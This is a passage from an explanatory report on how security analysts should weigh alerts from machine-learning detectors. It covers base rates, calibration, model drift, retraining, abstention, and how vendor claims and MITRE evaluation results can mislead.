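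*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* similarly uses time, calculating how long a defender should wait after a signal before acting on it. In the paper's simulations, a simple waiting policy did better than policies often used in practice, including one based on Bayes' theorem. Waiting makes most sense for disruptive responses, such as locking out a user. There is less reason to delay investigating, since the Illinois intruder used the server for as long as nobody intervened.

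Precision per incident can be higher or lower than precision per alert, because false alarms can be merged too. Axelsson assumed that benign activity also comes in groups of ten records, so a million records make 100,000 events. A false positive rate of 1 in 100,000 then means one false alarm and two intrusions a day, and precision is 67% both per alert and per incident. Suppose instead that each false alarm concerns a single, unrelated record. There would be ten false alarms a day, and the 20 alerts on intrusive records would merge into two incidents. Precision would still be 67% per alert but only 17% per incident.

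A false positive rate is also hard to interpret without knowing what it is a share of. If software starts writing ten records where it used to write one, the false positive rate per record can fall to a tenth of what it was while the analyst gets just as many false alarms. One solution is to count false alarms per day. *ML-Powered LDAP Reconnaissance Detection using Weak Supervision* (2026) describes a CrowdStrike model that looks for intruders searching a company's directory of users and computers. Its low setting catches as many malicious searches as possible while averaging less than one false positive per customer per day, and its medium setting lowers that limit to half of one.

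A customer can easily judge whether that workload is acceptable, but it isn't a measure of precision. If a company suffers one such search a year and the model catches it, a false alarm every two days means a precision of about 0.5%. That is low enough to annoy people, but it is ten times the 0.05% threshold.

A detector's published results can depend heavily on what is counted. In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) examined research detectors that model a computer's programs, files and connections as a network of points. One detector, ThreaTrace, raised 994 alarms on a standard dataset, but only seven were on points labelled as part of the attack in its own list. That is a precision of 0.7%, but the published scoring method gives 93.8%. The method credits detections and drops false alarms within two steps of a labelled point, which turns 994 alarms into 12,847 "detections".

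A false alarm close to an attack could still be useful if it leads an analyst to the attack, but closeness alone is weak evidence that the alarm would have helped. When Moon and colleagues examined another detector's false alarms, they found that comparable harmless points were also often close to the attack.

### Precision of learned detectors in production

Learned detectors have rarely been measured in real deployments, and most of the measurements come from the companies that built the detectors. The reported precision is far higher than the Illinois rules achieved, but much of the gap comes from differences in what the detectors do.

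The most direct comparison with rules comes from CrowdStrike. Intruders sometimes steal its customers' accounts to switch off its protections. *Identifying Security Platform Product Abuse with Machine Learning* (Drew, Brautbar et al., 2026) compared a new system for detecting this abuse with the company's existing rules over five months of live use. The system combines a model that finds unusual activity with risk factors that investigators ranked by hand. Of its 173 reviewed alerts, 13.3% were real, compared with 3.7% of 1,925 alerts from the rules. In this case, an analyst would have been wrong to trust the new system's alerts less than those from the rules.

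Those percentages amount to about 23 real alerts from the model and 71 from the rules, so higher precision alone doesn't mean the model found more abuse. But on known incidents, Drew and colleagues report 35% better coverage with 30% fewer alerts.

*ADR* (2026) describes a system that monitors companies' use of AI agents for security problems. Analysts judged 34% of the alerts that reached them true positives and 49% false positives. The remaining 17% were correct detections of harmless activity, mostly by internal teams who attack their own company to test it. These are the kind of benign triggers that Alahmadi and colleagues heard about, so a learned detector, like a rule-based one, can fail to account for context.

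*Democratizing ML for Enterprise Security* (Momeni, Zhang et al., 2025) describes a system at Google that puts a deliberately loose rule in front of a model. One use is to find reverse shells, which are connections that a compromised machine makes to an attacker's server so that the attacker can control it. Google's computers log up to about 250 billion events a day. The rule passes about 70,000 of them to the model, which flags about five, and people receive about one ticket every two days once duplicates are removed. In a test on a year of command lines, the model made 53 correct detections and 30 false ones, a precision of 64%. A version that Google trained once and never updated had a precision of 29%.

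The pipeline passes on about one event in 50 billion, a far lower rate than the 1 in 100,000 that Axelsson thought might be unattainable. But most of those events could never have been mistaken for a reverse shell. The model itself selects about one in 14,000 of the events that the rule lets through, which is impressive but much closer to Axelsson's figure.

Microsoft reports the highest figure. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (Freitas and Gharib, 2026) describes an agent that uses language models to investigate security incidents and raises an alert when it finds malicious activity that earlier alerts missed. Customers graded 1,088 of its alerts and judged 80.1% correct. They chose which alerts to grade, so the figure for all alerts could differ.

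| Source | What the detector looks for | Judged detections | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drew and colleagues | Abuse of a security platform | 173 | 13.3% |
| *ADR* | Security problems involving AI agents | not given | 34% |
| Momeni and colleagues | Reverse shells | 83 | 64% |
| Freitas and Gharib | Activity that earlier alerts missed | 1,088 | 80.1% |

The rows can't be ranked because the detectors face different base rates. Microsoft's agent examines only incidents that other software has already prioritized, and it raises alerts in about 15% of them. If 80% of these alerts are correct, at least about 12% of the incidents contained something that earlier alerts had missed. At a base rate of 12%, a likelihood ratio of about 30 is enough for 80% precision. At Axelsson's site, a detector with the same ratio would have a precision of 0.06%.

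Detectors avoid Axelsson's problem, without the extraordinary accuracy he thought they would need, by filtering events in stages. Each stage removes events that are almost certainly harmless, so the next one works with a higher base rate of attacks. But later stages can't catch an attack that an earlier one wrongly discarded, and precision doesn't reflect those misses.

### Which doubts the argument supports

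If an analyst knows only that a typical detector has flagged something, the rarity of attacks is an excellent reason to believe that the alert is probably false. It can also justify giving a category of alerts low priority, or filtering them out, when the SOC has measured how often those alerts are real and the rate is below its threshold for action. Scans that the network blocks automatically are a plausible example. But closing an alert unread merely because most alerts are false is a mistake, since a 2% chance of a serious intrusion is well worth an hour's work.

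Analysts can also count the rarity of attacks twice. If a vendor says that a model is "99% accurate" or has a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the analyst should allow for the rarity of attacks, because those figures leave it out. Measured precision, the share of alerts that turned out to be real, already includes it. If an analyst learns that 64% of a detector's alerts in her own SOC were real and then lowers that figure because attacks are rare, she will trust the detector too little.

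A precision measured at another SOC needs adjusting, but the adjustment can go either way. A detector with a likelihood ratio of 30 has a precision of about 80% in a SOC where 12% of the incidents it examines are malicious, and about 23% in one where 1% are. If the precision was measured in the second SOC, an analyst in the first should trust the detector's alerts more than that measurement suggests.

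## The argument that scores lose their meaning as data change

A model's measured precision and its scores on individual alerts can be right in one SOC and wrong in another. Scores that were accurate when the vendor shipped the model may also be misleading a year later, because networks, software and attacks keep changing. Researchers call this change drift. It is a good reason to doubt that a 90% score is accurate, but a weaker reason to doubt that the alert is worth investigating.

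### Measuring calibration

A SOC can check calibration by taking alerts whose outcomes it knows, grouping them by score range, and comparing each group's average score with the share of its alerts that turned out to be real.

| Alerts in bin | Average score | Real attacks | Share that are real | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 600 | 10% | 6 | 1% | 9 points |
| 300 | 50% | 30 | 10% | 40 points |
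| 100 | 90% | 40 | 40% | 50 points |

A reliability diagram plots the share that are real against the average score, with one point per bin. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. All three points here would lie below it, because the scores are too high. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the number of alerts in each bin:

ECE = Σ (alerts in bin / all alerts) × |share real − average score|

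For the table, that is 0.6 × 9 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.1 × 50, or 22.4 percentage points.

These percentages are badly wrong, but the model ranks alerts well. An analyst who opens the 100 highest-scoring alerts finds 40 of the 76 attacks, while 100 alerts picked at random would contain about eight. If she uses scores only to sort her queue, the wrong percentages don't matter. Recalibration would change 90% to 40%, 50% to 10% and 10% to 1%, which would reduce the ECE on these alerts to zero without changing the order of the queue.

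A low ECE doesn't make a score useful, as Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025) explain in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*. A model that gave all 1,000 alerts a score of 7.6% would have an ECE of zero but would be useless for sorting them. Bins with many events can also hide errors in smaller bins. Suppose 999,900 events out of a million correctly score close to zero, and the other 100 score 90% although only ten are attacks. The ECE over all events is less than 0.01 percentage points, but every score an analyst sees is 80 points too high. A SOC should therefore calculate ECE over its alerts alone.

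### Correcting a score for the base rate

A model can be perfectly calibrated on its training data and still give the wrong percentages in a SOC where attacks are rarer. Suppose half the training examples were attacks. The odds of an attack start at 1 to 1, and a score of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, so the evidence behind the score has a likelihood ratio of 9. In a SOC where one event in 1,000 is an attack, the odds start at 1 to 999. By Bayes' theorem, the same evidence raises them to 9 to 999, a probability of about 0.9%.

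For a score *s*, a share of attacks π in the training data and a share π′ in the SOC, the corrected score is

*s*′ = *s*(π′/π) / [*s*(π′/π) + (1 − *s*)(1 − π′)/(1 − π)]

The table applies this to a model whose training data were half attacks.

| Original score | If 1 event in 1,000 is an attack | If 1 event in 100 is an attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| 99% | 9% | 50% |
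| 99.9% | 50% | 91% |

An analyst is right to discount a score of "90%" a hundredfold, to 0.9%. She should still open the alert, because 0.9% is about 18 times the 0.05% threshold from the earlier example.

Developers often have good reasons to train on an unrealistic mix. In *LAMDA*, Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) aimed for equal numbers of harmless and malicious Android apps to expose models to more kinds of malware. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) varied the mix used to train Drebin, a well-known Android malware detector. Raising the share of malware from 10% to 50% cut the number of missed malicious apps from 3,851 to 1,793 but increased false positives from 965 to 3,728. That is a good trade if missing a malicious app is more than about 1.3 times as bad as a false positive.

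The correction is easy to misapply. An analyst who applies it to scores that the vendor has already adjusted, or has recalibrated on the customer's own alerts, counts the rarity of attacks twice. The base rate must also be the share of attacks among the events that reach the model, which other filters may already have screened. If one in ten of those events is an attack, a score of 90% from the same model means a 50% chance of an attack.

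### What recalibration can repair

Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending TRANSCEND*, distinguish three kinds of change in data: in the base rate, in how often particular features appear, and in what those features imply about whether something is malicious. They add that it can be extremely hard to tell how much of a model's error comes from each. It is more practical for an analyst to ask whether attacks have become more or less common, whether harmless activity has changed, or whether attackers have changed their methods.

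If only the frequency of attacks has changed, recalibration fully corrects the scores. The formula shifts all the scores in the same direction without changing their order.

Recalibration only partly corrects the scores when harmless activity changes. Suppose the SOC in the first table installs a new backup system, which adds 300 harmless alerts to the 100 that score around 90%. The share of real attacks in that bin drops from 40% to 10%. Recalibration would relabel all 400 alerts as 10%, which is right on average, but the backup alerts are almost certainly harmless and the others are still 40% likely to be real. An analyst who recognizes the backup server can do better than the recalibrated score. Getting the same improvement without the analyst would require retraining the model on examples of the new backups or filtering out their alerts.

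Recalibration is least useful when attackers change their methods. If ten new attacks score close to zero along with a million harmless events, the correct score for that group is 0.001%, and nobody will investigate those events. Retraining on examples of the new attacks may help. Barbero and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a new family of malware looks identical to harmless apps in every feature the model uses, so the developers have to find new features.

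### Random and time-ordered tests

Pendlebury and colleagues showed how much ignoring time can inflate a detector's measured performance. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware, and tested Drebin and another detector, MaMaDroid. In one test, they split the apps randomly into ten parts and tested the detectors on each part after training them on the other nine. In the other, they trained the detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 and 2016. They reported F1, which combines precision with recall (the share of malware that the detector catches) and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Drebin's F1 was 0.91 in the random test and 0.58 in the time-ordered test, while MaMaDroid's was 0.83 and 0.32.

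Malware comes in families of similar programs. A random split usually puts some members of each family in the training data, whereas a deployed detector faces families that didn't exist during training. So the gap reflects more than decay. The random test's F1 of 0.91 overstated how well Drebin could detect malware in future apps, even when it was newly trained.

Most of the lost performance was in recall. Over the two years, monthly precision averaged 75% for Drebin and 77% for MaMaDroid, while recall averaged 48% and 20%. About three quarters of the old models' alerts were still correct, but Drebin missed about half of the malware and MaMaDroid about four fifths.

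### What goes wrong as a model ages

Haque and colleagues found the same pattern over a longer period. Their dataset has just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015. They trained four kinds of model on apps from 2013 and 2014, holding back the last month of each year for testing, and tested them on later years as well. These are the results for LightGBM, a popular method based on decision trees. The last column divides the share of malware caught by the share of benign apps flagged.

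| Test period | F1 | Malware missed | Benign apps flagged | Likelihood ratio of an alert |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2013–2014 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.69% | 37 |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.85% | 27 |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.30% | 28 |

F1 exaggerates the problem somewhat because it depends on the base rate. In one of Pendlebury and colleagues' tests, MaMaDroid had an F1 of 0.30 when 10% of the test apps were malware and 0.96 when 90% were. Haque and colleagues had trouble finding enough malware for several years, including 2017 and 2024, and F1 fell sharply in those two years. But the share of malware missed, which doesn't depend on the base rate, also rose greatly.

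By comparison, the likelihood ratio of an alert barely changed. These ratios are rough because they come from averages over very different years, and for one of the other three models the ratio fell by two thirds in 2016–2017 before recovering. Even so, this kind of drift gives an analyst much more reason to worry about what an old model misses than to doubt the alerts it raises.

Some other detectors learn what is normal on a network, and they will raise more false alarms when normal activity changes. This can lower precision a lot in a live network. Google's reverse-shell detector, for example, had a precision of 64% when it was updated and 29% when it was not.

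It isn't clear why the Android models' false positive rates stayed so low. Haque and colleagues suggest that benign apps behaved consistently over time. In *McNdroid*, however, Kamol, Lopez and colleagues (2026) measured how far 858,859 apps had moved from their 2013 patterns and found that benign apps had changed more than malware. Both could be partly right, because a benign app can change a lot without starting to look like malware from 2013.

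Kamol and colleagues also found that a model's ranking of apps held up much better than its verdicts. They trained XGBoost, another tree-based method, on the permissions, code and other fixed features of apps from 2013. Its F1 was 91.5% on apps from 2014 but averaged 31.5% on apps from 2018 to 2025. Over the same periods, the chance that a random malicious app scored higher than a random benign one fell only from 98% to 85%. A lower alert threshold would therefore recover some of the missed malware. But recalibration cannot fix the rise in the share of malicious and benign pairs ranked in the wrong order, from about 2% to 15%.

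### Retraining

Regular retraining weakens the argument from drift, and it may not need many new labels. Pendlebury and colleagues retrained Drebin every month on the apps whose verdicts were least certain. Labeling 709 apps over two years, about one a day, raised its average F1 from 0.58 to 0.71. Labeling all 71,988 raised it only to 0.82, so about 1% of the labels produced more than half the improvement.

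A SOC also may not need to retrain on a fixed schedule. Mishra and Stamp (2025), in *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware*, grouped similar malware samples and retrained their models when the groups became less distinct. Accuracy was generally within 1% of that achieved by periodic retraining, and far better than with no retraining.

Still, retraining doesn't always stop the decline. Herzog and colleagues followed ten Android malware classifiers for 30 months, up to December 2024, and updated each monthly with 400 new labels. All ten lost 0.8 to 1.6 points of F1 per month. When they ran five of the methods on three older datasets, performance mostly held steady or improved, so decline on this scale isn't inevitable. The method of updating also matters. When Kamol and colleagues gave two methods 400 labels a month, one scored 71 out of 100 on the 2018–2025 apps and the other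 scored 21.

Retraining also depends on correct labels. Barbero and colleagues tested DroidEvolver, a detector that updates itself using its own verdicts as labels. It held up for most of a two-year test but deteriorated in the last four months, as wrong verdicts led to worse updates, which produced more wrong verdicts. A SOC could create a similar loop by retraining on its analysts' decisions. If analysts close alerts about real attacks unread and record them as false positives, the next version of the model will learn to score such attacks low.

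### Withholding uncertain verdicts

A detector can also abstain, passing a case to a person when its verdict is unreliable. Transcendent, a system built by Barbero and colleagues, decides when to abstain by comparing each new app with earlier apps in the class the model assigned it to. Suppose the model labels an app as malware, and only two of 100 earlier malicious apps were as unlike the rest of their class as this one. The app gets a value of 0.02, and Transcendent withholds the verdict if that is below the threshold for malware.

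Drebin, trained on apps from 2014 and tested on the following four years, became worse than random guessing in less than a year when it could not abstain. Its average F1 over the four years was 0.48. When one version of Transcendent decided when to abstain, the remaining verdicts had an average F1 of 0.83, and with another version they had 0.95. Abstaining based on the model's own probabilities was much less effective, raising F1 only from 0.46 to 0.53 in the first version. An analyst who trusts an aging model whenever its score is high relies on the signal that did badly in this test.

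Transcendent withheld about 26 verdicts a day, which somebody then has to investigate. In two of its three versions, F1 among the withheld verdicts was zero, which means that the model caught no malware among those apps. Barbero and colleagues conclude that every withheld verdict in those versions would have been wrong, but F1 takes no account of benign apps that the model correctly cleared. At 26 a day, Transcendent withheld about 38,000 verdicts in four years, and the whole dataset contains only 26,387 malicious apps. Many of the withheld apps must therefore have been benign, and the model may have been right about a good number of them.

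The gains were smaller in Herzog and colleagues' more recent data. They tested 16 ways of scoring confidence, including four versions of Transcendent that set thresholds by a different method. Abstention raised F1 on the remaining verdicts by six or seven points for the Transcendent versions, but lowered it for nine of the 16 scores. Over the 30 months, 13 of the 16 became worse at separating wrong verdicts from right ones.

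Some of the confidence scores were misleading. One score measures an app's distance from typical examples. Among the 1% of verdicts with the highest confidence on this score, 16.8% were wrong, compared with a typical error rate of 8.1% across all verdicts. An analyst who checked only the uncertain verdicts would miss those errors. Analysts can therefore reasonably ask for evidence that a model's confidence predicts its errors on recent data, even if the model is fairly accurate.

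### A simulation of confidence displays

Chowdhury and Tanvir's simulation, published in January 2026, whose cost-based threshold came up earlier, compared ways of displaying a model's confidence. The paper includes a plan for a study with 40 people, but its results come from fixed rules that stand in for analysts. Each record in UNSW-NB15, a public collection of labeled network traffic, served as an alert. Two models, a logistic regression and a random forest, scored each alert.

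| Simulated display | Escalate if | Logistic regression: misses / false alarms | Random forest: misses / false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verdict only | Raw score is at least 50% | 23,693 / 12,959 | 27,400 / 12,034 |
| Raw score | Raw score is at least 70% | 32,490 / 9,285 | 27,509 / 7,681 |
| Calibrated score and advice | Calibrated score is at least 9.09% | 2,286 / 20,396 | 77 / 18,007 |

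The good result in the bottom row can't be credited to calibration alone, because that display also has a much lower cutoff. When Chowdhury and Tanvir raised the cutoff for calibrated scores, costs rose rapidly, so the low cutoff clearly matters. They don't report results for raw scores with the 9.09% cutoff, which would show how much calibration contributed. The display also has a safeguard that escalates uncertain alerts, defined as those with calibrated scores between 45% and 55%. The 9.09% cutoff already escalates all of these, so the safeguard never changes a decision.

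Chowdhury and Tanvir argue that showing raw confidence leads to damaging misses. For the random forest, however, showing the raw score added only 109 misses and removed 4,353 false alarms compared with showing the verdict alone. Since they count a miss as ten false alarms, the raw-score display had a slightly lower weighted error total. The result also depends on their assumption that analysts who see a raw score will escalate only at 70% or above, which a simulation can't test.

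The simulation includes no drift. It contains at least 32,490 attacks, so its base rate is far higher than in most SOCs. Before using the 9.09% cutoff, a SOC would have to correct the scores for its own base rate.

### How much doubt drift justifies

Only extreme drift would make most alerts not worth opening. The detector in the first section had a precision of 24%. At the same base rate, the likelihood ratio of its alerts would have to shrink more than 600-fold for precision to fall to the 0.05% threshold. The largest drop in Haque and colleagues' averages was about threefold, and the gap between the two versions of Google's system corresponds to a little over fourfold. A fourfold drop would reduce the detector's precision from 24% to about 7%. A drop of that size could matter for an alert that was only just worth opening, such as one with a probability of 0.1%.

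Analysts should also discount a model retrained last week less heavily than one that nobody has touched for two years. But a model's age is only a rough guide, because the F1 of Haque and colleagues' models dropped in 2017 and partly recovered between 2019 and 2022 without retraining. A recent change in the SOC's network, such as the new backup system, may be a better reason for doubt than the date of the model's last update.

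Analysts can spot some signs that a model is getting worse without knowing which verdicts were right. Barbero and colleagues note that a rising rate of withheld verdicts is one such sign. Kamol and colleagues trained three models, one each on apps' fixed features, their behavior when run, and the structure of their code. The models mostly agreed about apps from 2014, but by 2024 they agreed less often than chance would predict. If two detectors that used to agree now often contradict each other, an analyst has good reason to trust both less until someone finds out why.

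Rules also go out of date. One manager told Mink and colleagues that signatures (rules that match known attacks) last no more than 30 to 90 days, even when his best people write them. He said models last at least 90 days, and perhaps as long as six months. This is one person's estimate, and he didn't define "last". But it suggests that an analyst who doubts a year-old model because of its age should be at least as doubtful of a year-old signature that nobody has revised. The signature's age may be harder to notice, because a signature doesn't produce a percentage that can become inaccurate, and it may just stop firing when attackers change their methods.

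## The argument from exaggerated vendor claims

A vendor's figures can mislead a customer even before drift makes them out of date. In *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have*, Mink and colleagues report that some of the practitioners they interviewed called machine learning overhyped. Buyers have good reason to discount vendors' pitches, but it is less clear that analysts should discount a product's alerts, because the best-documented exaggerations concern how many attacks a product catches rather than how often its alerts are correct.

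### True figures that mislead

A vendor can mislead people without saying anything false. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is probably the easiest figure to misuse. On the simulated Air Force day described earlier, only 43 of 660,000 sessions were attacks, so a program that never raised an alert would have been 99.99% accurate.

Testing a detector on equal numbers of attacks and benign events hides the effect of the base rate. If it catches 99% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the benign events, 99% of its alerts are real. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with the same error rates but 100 benign events for every attack. The detector is still 99% accurate, but only about half of its alerts are real.

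A detection rate means little without a false positive rate, since a program that flags everything detects 100% of attacks.

Vendors can also choose whose results to report. If a product's precision ranges from 5% to 60% across its customers, an average over the five best is accurate but higher than most buyers will get in their own SOCs. The same bias can arise unintentionally, because customers who dropped the product over its false positives no longer supply data.

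Finally, the test data may be too similar to the training data. Time-ordered testing deals with one form of this problem. Another form is leakage, where test data gets into the training data. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) measured its effect on language models during fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a model to a task. Leaking 20% of the test data raised F1 by 0.08 to 0.11.

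### Flaws in published research

Researchers with no product to sell make many of the same mistakes, so an inflated figure isn't proof of dishonesty. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson examined the use of machine learning to detect network intrusions. According to Arp and colleagues, the study identified unrealistic baselines for comparison and "semantic gaps" in anomaly detection. A semantic gap is the difference between a model's output, such as a flag on unusual traffic, and what an analyst needs to know, such as whether that traffic is an attack.

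A decade later, Arp and colleagues looked for ten flaws in 30 papers from the four leading security conferences. Two reviewers read each paper and gave its authors the benefit of the doubt. Every paper had at least three of the flaws. In 27 papers the data didn't properly represent the real problem, and in 22 the model was trained on information it wouldn't have in practice. More than half of the papers tested only in a laboratory, and more than half used unsuitable performance measures. Arp and colleagues contacted 135 of the papers' authors. The 49 who replied agreed with the findings 63% of the time on average.

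Arp and colleagues ran experiments to measure how much flaws in a paper's method distort its results. In one, they trained Drebin, the Android malware detector from the previous section, on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores. Then they replaced the malicious apps with 1,000 from Google Play. Accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%, but the share of malware that Drebin missed rose from 3.6% to 15.4%. In the first version, the web address of Google Play was one of the five strongest signs that an app was harmless. The model had partly learned which store an app came from, which doesn't help detect malware at a company whose staff get all their apps from Google Play.

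In another experiment, Arp and colleagues compared Kitsune, a detector that combines several neural networks to spot unusual network traffic, with a method that only counts packets in ten-second windows. They used a recording of a network infected with the Mirai malware. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, Kitsune caught 88.2% of the malicious traffic and the packet count caught 99.6%. The recording was much too easy a test, because harmless traffic seems to stop when the attack begins. Kitsune may still be better at finding quieter attacks, but its high score on this recording isn't evidence of that.

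More than half of the 30 papers also failed to deal properly with attackers who try to evade or corrupt the model. Buyers don't seem to make up for this, because few of Mink and colleagues' interviewees treated resistance to such attacks as a key factor in choosing a tool. A detection rate measured against attackers who ignore the detector will probably overstate how often it catches attackers who study it first.

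Newer research has similar problems. Evertz and colleagues checked 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 on language models and security for nine flaws. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the flaws they contained. The two lists of flaws differ, so this count isn't directly comparable with the older one. None of the papers' six main topics is alert triage, but one of the flaws is relevant to triage products built on language models. A single model name can cover several versions, and Evertz and colleagues found that precision and recall changed significantly with the version. A vendor's product may therefore behave differently a few months after the vendor tested it.

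### What "100%" means in MITRE's tests

For years, MITRE's ATT&CK Evaluations were widely seen as the gold standard of independent security testing. MITRE's staff imitate known groups of attackers, step by step, on computers monitored by the participating vendors' products. The evaluations "do not rank vendors", according to MITRE (2025).

Vendors publish their own interpretations of the evaluation results. Sophos (2025) announced that its product had detected "100% of adversary behaviors" in that year's two attack scenarios. Cybereason advertised "100% Detection, Visibility, Accuracy and SOC Efficiency" for the same round, in which only 11 vendors took part. Since both claim 100% detection, that figure doesn't help a buyer choose between them.

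A 100% score can be correct and still reveal little about how a product performs in daily use. *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, by Forrester, a firm that advises technology buyers, points out that ordinary users take some of the same steps as the attackers, such as opening a Unix shell (a window for typing commands). A product that flags every shell will detect that step but also flag system administrators. Vendors can turn on settings that nobody would use in a real network. They get a day to change their configuration and be retested, and in past rounds some vendors' products issued thousands of alerts in a single scenario. The attackers are also well known, and Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evals* argues that detecting them should be "the floor" for a security product.

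In 2024 MITRE added harmless background activity to the test and began reporting false positives and the number of alerts. William Booth, who runs the evaluations, told CyberScoop that some vendors had higher false positive rates than detection rates. He also said, in remarks that MITRE reproduces on its site, that some vendors had 100% detections but a false positive rate of 90%.

If a product flags 100% of malicious actions and 90% of harmless ones, the likelihood ratio of its alerts is 1.1. An alert would raise a 1% probability of attack to 1.1%, so the analyst would learn almost nothing from it. The product would do better on a real network, because MITRE used harmless actions that resemble attacks, and most network activity doesn't. But a SOC buys a detector largely to distinguish attacks from harmless actions that resemble them.

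Some vendors did well on both measures. Cybereason reported 100% coverage in the 2024 round with no false positives and no configuration changes, which addresses most of Forrester's suspicions. This is a better result than a high detection rate alone, but the test was small. According to Palo Alto Networks' *MITRE ATT&CK 2024*, one stage required vendors to avoid alerting on 20 harmless actions. A product that wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions would have an 82% chance of flagging none of the 20. At the same rate, it would raise about 6,600 false alarms on the simulated Air Force day. The real number would probably be lower, because ordinary activity is easier to recognize as harmless than MITRE's examples, but a test of 20 actions is too small to show how much lower.

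### The vendors that left

The number of participating vendors fell from 30 in 2022 to 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025, according to Techzine. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks withdrew before the 2025 round, each saying it wanted to concentrate on developing its products. When Palo Alto Networks announced its withdrawal, it mentioned its "100% technique-level detections" in the previous two rounds.

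The three left one round after MITRE started counting false positives, which may make a buyer suspicious. A product manager at another vendor, ManageEngine, told Infosecurity Magazine (*Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test*, 2025) that the new count of alerts was a challenge for vendors. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, gave less damning explanations: taking part uses a lot of staff time, MITRE may have made the test too hard that year, and it had stopped running a forum where vendors helped set the test's objectives. Igal Gofman, an engineering director at CrowdStrike, which did take part, said that the evaluations had become "vendor theater", with companies spending heavily to win publicity.

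Palo Alto Networks has since entered another independent test, which counts against the idea that it simply wants to avoid scrutiny. In *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, Poireault (2026) reports that CrowdStrike, Sophos, Fortinet and Broadcom have joined Palo Alto Networks in PIVOT, a six-month program run by the British company SE Labs. SE Labs' hackers imitate known groups and carry out each attack in full to see where a product stops it, or only detects it while the intruder continues. Analysts from Gartner and Forrester will check the evidence before SE Labs publishes the results, expected in January 2027.

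A vendor's withdrawal from MITRE's test is weak evidence that its product is bad. The withdrawals matter more because buyers can no longer compare most of the large vendors on the same attacks and the same harmless activity.

### Half the malware, with few false alarms

The widest documented gap between advertised and measured performance comes from tests of malware detectors. In April 2022, the testing company AV-Test gave 17 of 20 products a perfect score and reported that the industry caught 99.8% of zero-day (previously unseen) malware files. In *AI ATAC 1*, Bridges, Weber and colleagues (2023) contrast these results with an experiment commissioned by the US Navy, in which they tested eight commercial detectors on 100,000 files, half of them malicious. Seven of the detectors caught only about half of the malware, and the eighth did better.

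An earlier experiment had similar results. Bridges, Oesch and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond the Hype*, tested four market-leading products on 3,536 files and found detection rates between 34% and 55%. Even combined, the four products missed 37% of the malware. The team chose varied and deliberately difficult files, including "polyglots", which work as more than one type of file, and every product missed all of those.

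Vendors could fairly object that testing different files would have given a different number. Neither 50% nor 99.8% is the detection rate a typical company would see. *Beyond the Hype* also left out products that consult the vendor's cloud service while running, and both experiments are old for this industry. Still, if half of a broad collection of malware gets past most of the leading products, it is hard to see how a buyer could have relied on the 99.8% figure.

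The same two experiments weaken the case for distrusting alerts. Every product in both had near-perfect precision, so the files they flagged were almost always malicious. The advertising had exaggerated how much malware the products would catch. An analyst who learned this should have worried more about the files the products let through, but had no new reason to doubt the ones they flagged.

But near-perfect precision is a figure from unrealistic data. If it means 99% on a collection that is half malware, the base-rate correction from the previous section lowers it to about 9% on computers where one new file in 1,000 is malicious. Each alert is still well worth opening at that precision.

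The experiments also support one of the vendors' main claims, that machine learning catches threats that signatures miss. In the Navy's experiment, signature-based products caught about 4% of the zero-day malware, and products based on machine learning caught roughly ten times as much, though still far less than the "nearly all" that vendors claimed. On malware that was already public, signatures did about as well as the models or better, so a company that dropped its signatures because of the advertising would have made a mistake.

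### What a claim is worth

Suppose a buyer believes that 30% of the products on the market are good. A vendor tells her that its product is 99% accurate. If vendors of good and bad products are equally likely to say this, the claim has a likelihood ratio of 1, and she should still give the product a 30% chance of being good.

Suppose the product passes an independent test that 80% of good products and 20% of bad ones pass. The likelihood ratio is 80/20, or 4. Her odds that the product is good rise from 3:7 to 12:7, which is a probability of 63%. The table applies the same calculation to other kinds of evidence, with invented figures.

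| Evidence | How often from a good product | How often from a bad product | Chance that the product is good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A claim that every vendor makes | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| A boast that vendors of bad products make more often | 60% | 90% | 22% |
| Failing the independent test | 20% | 80% | 10% |
| Passing the independent test | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| 3 real attacks in the first 20 alerts | 21% | 0.6% | 93% |

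Exaggeration counts against a product only if vendors of bad products exaggerate more often than vendors of good ones. Even then, in the second row, an exaggerated claim lowers the chance that a product is good only modestly, from 30% to 22%. The absence of exaggerated claims would be far more informative. On the same figures, 40% of good products and 10% of bad ones come without them, which would make their absence as good a sign as passing the independent test. Nobody seems to have measured how often vendors of good and bad products exaggerate, so a buyer who treats exaggeration as proof of a bad product is guessing.

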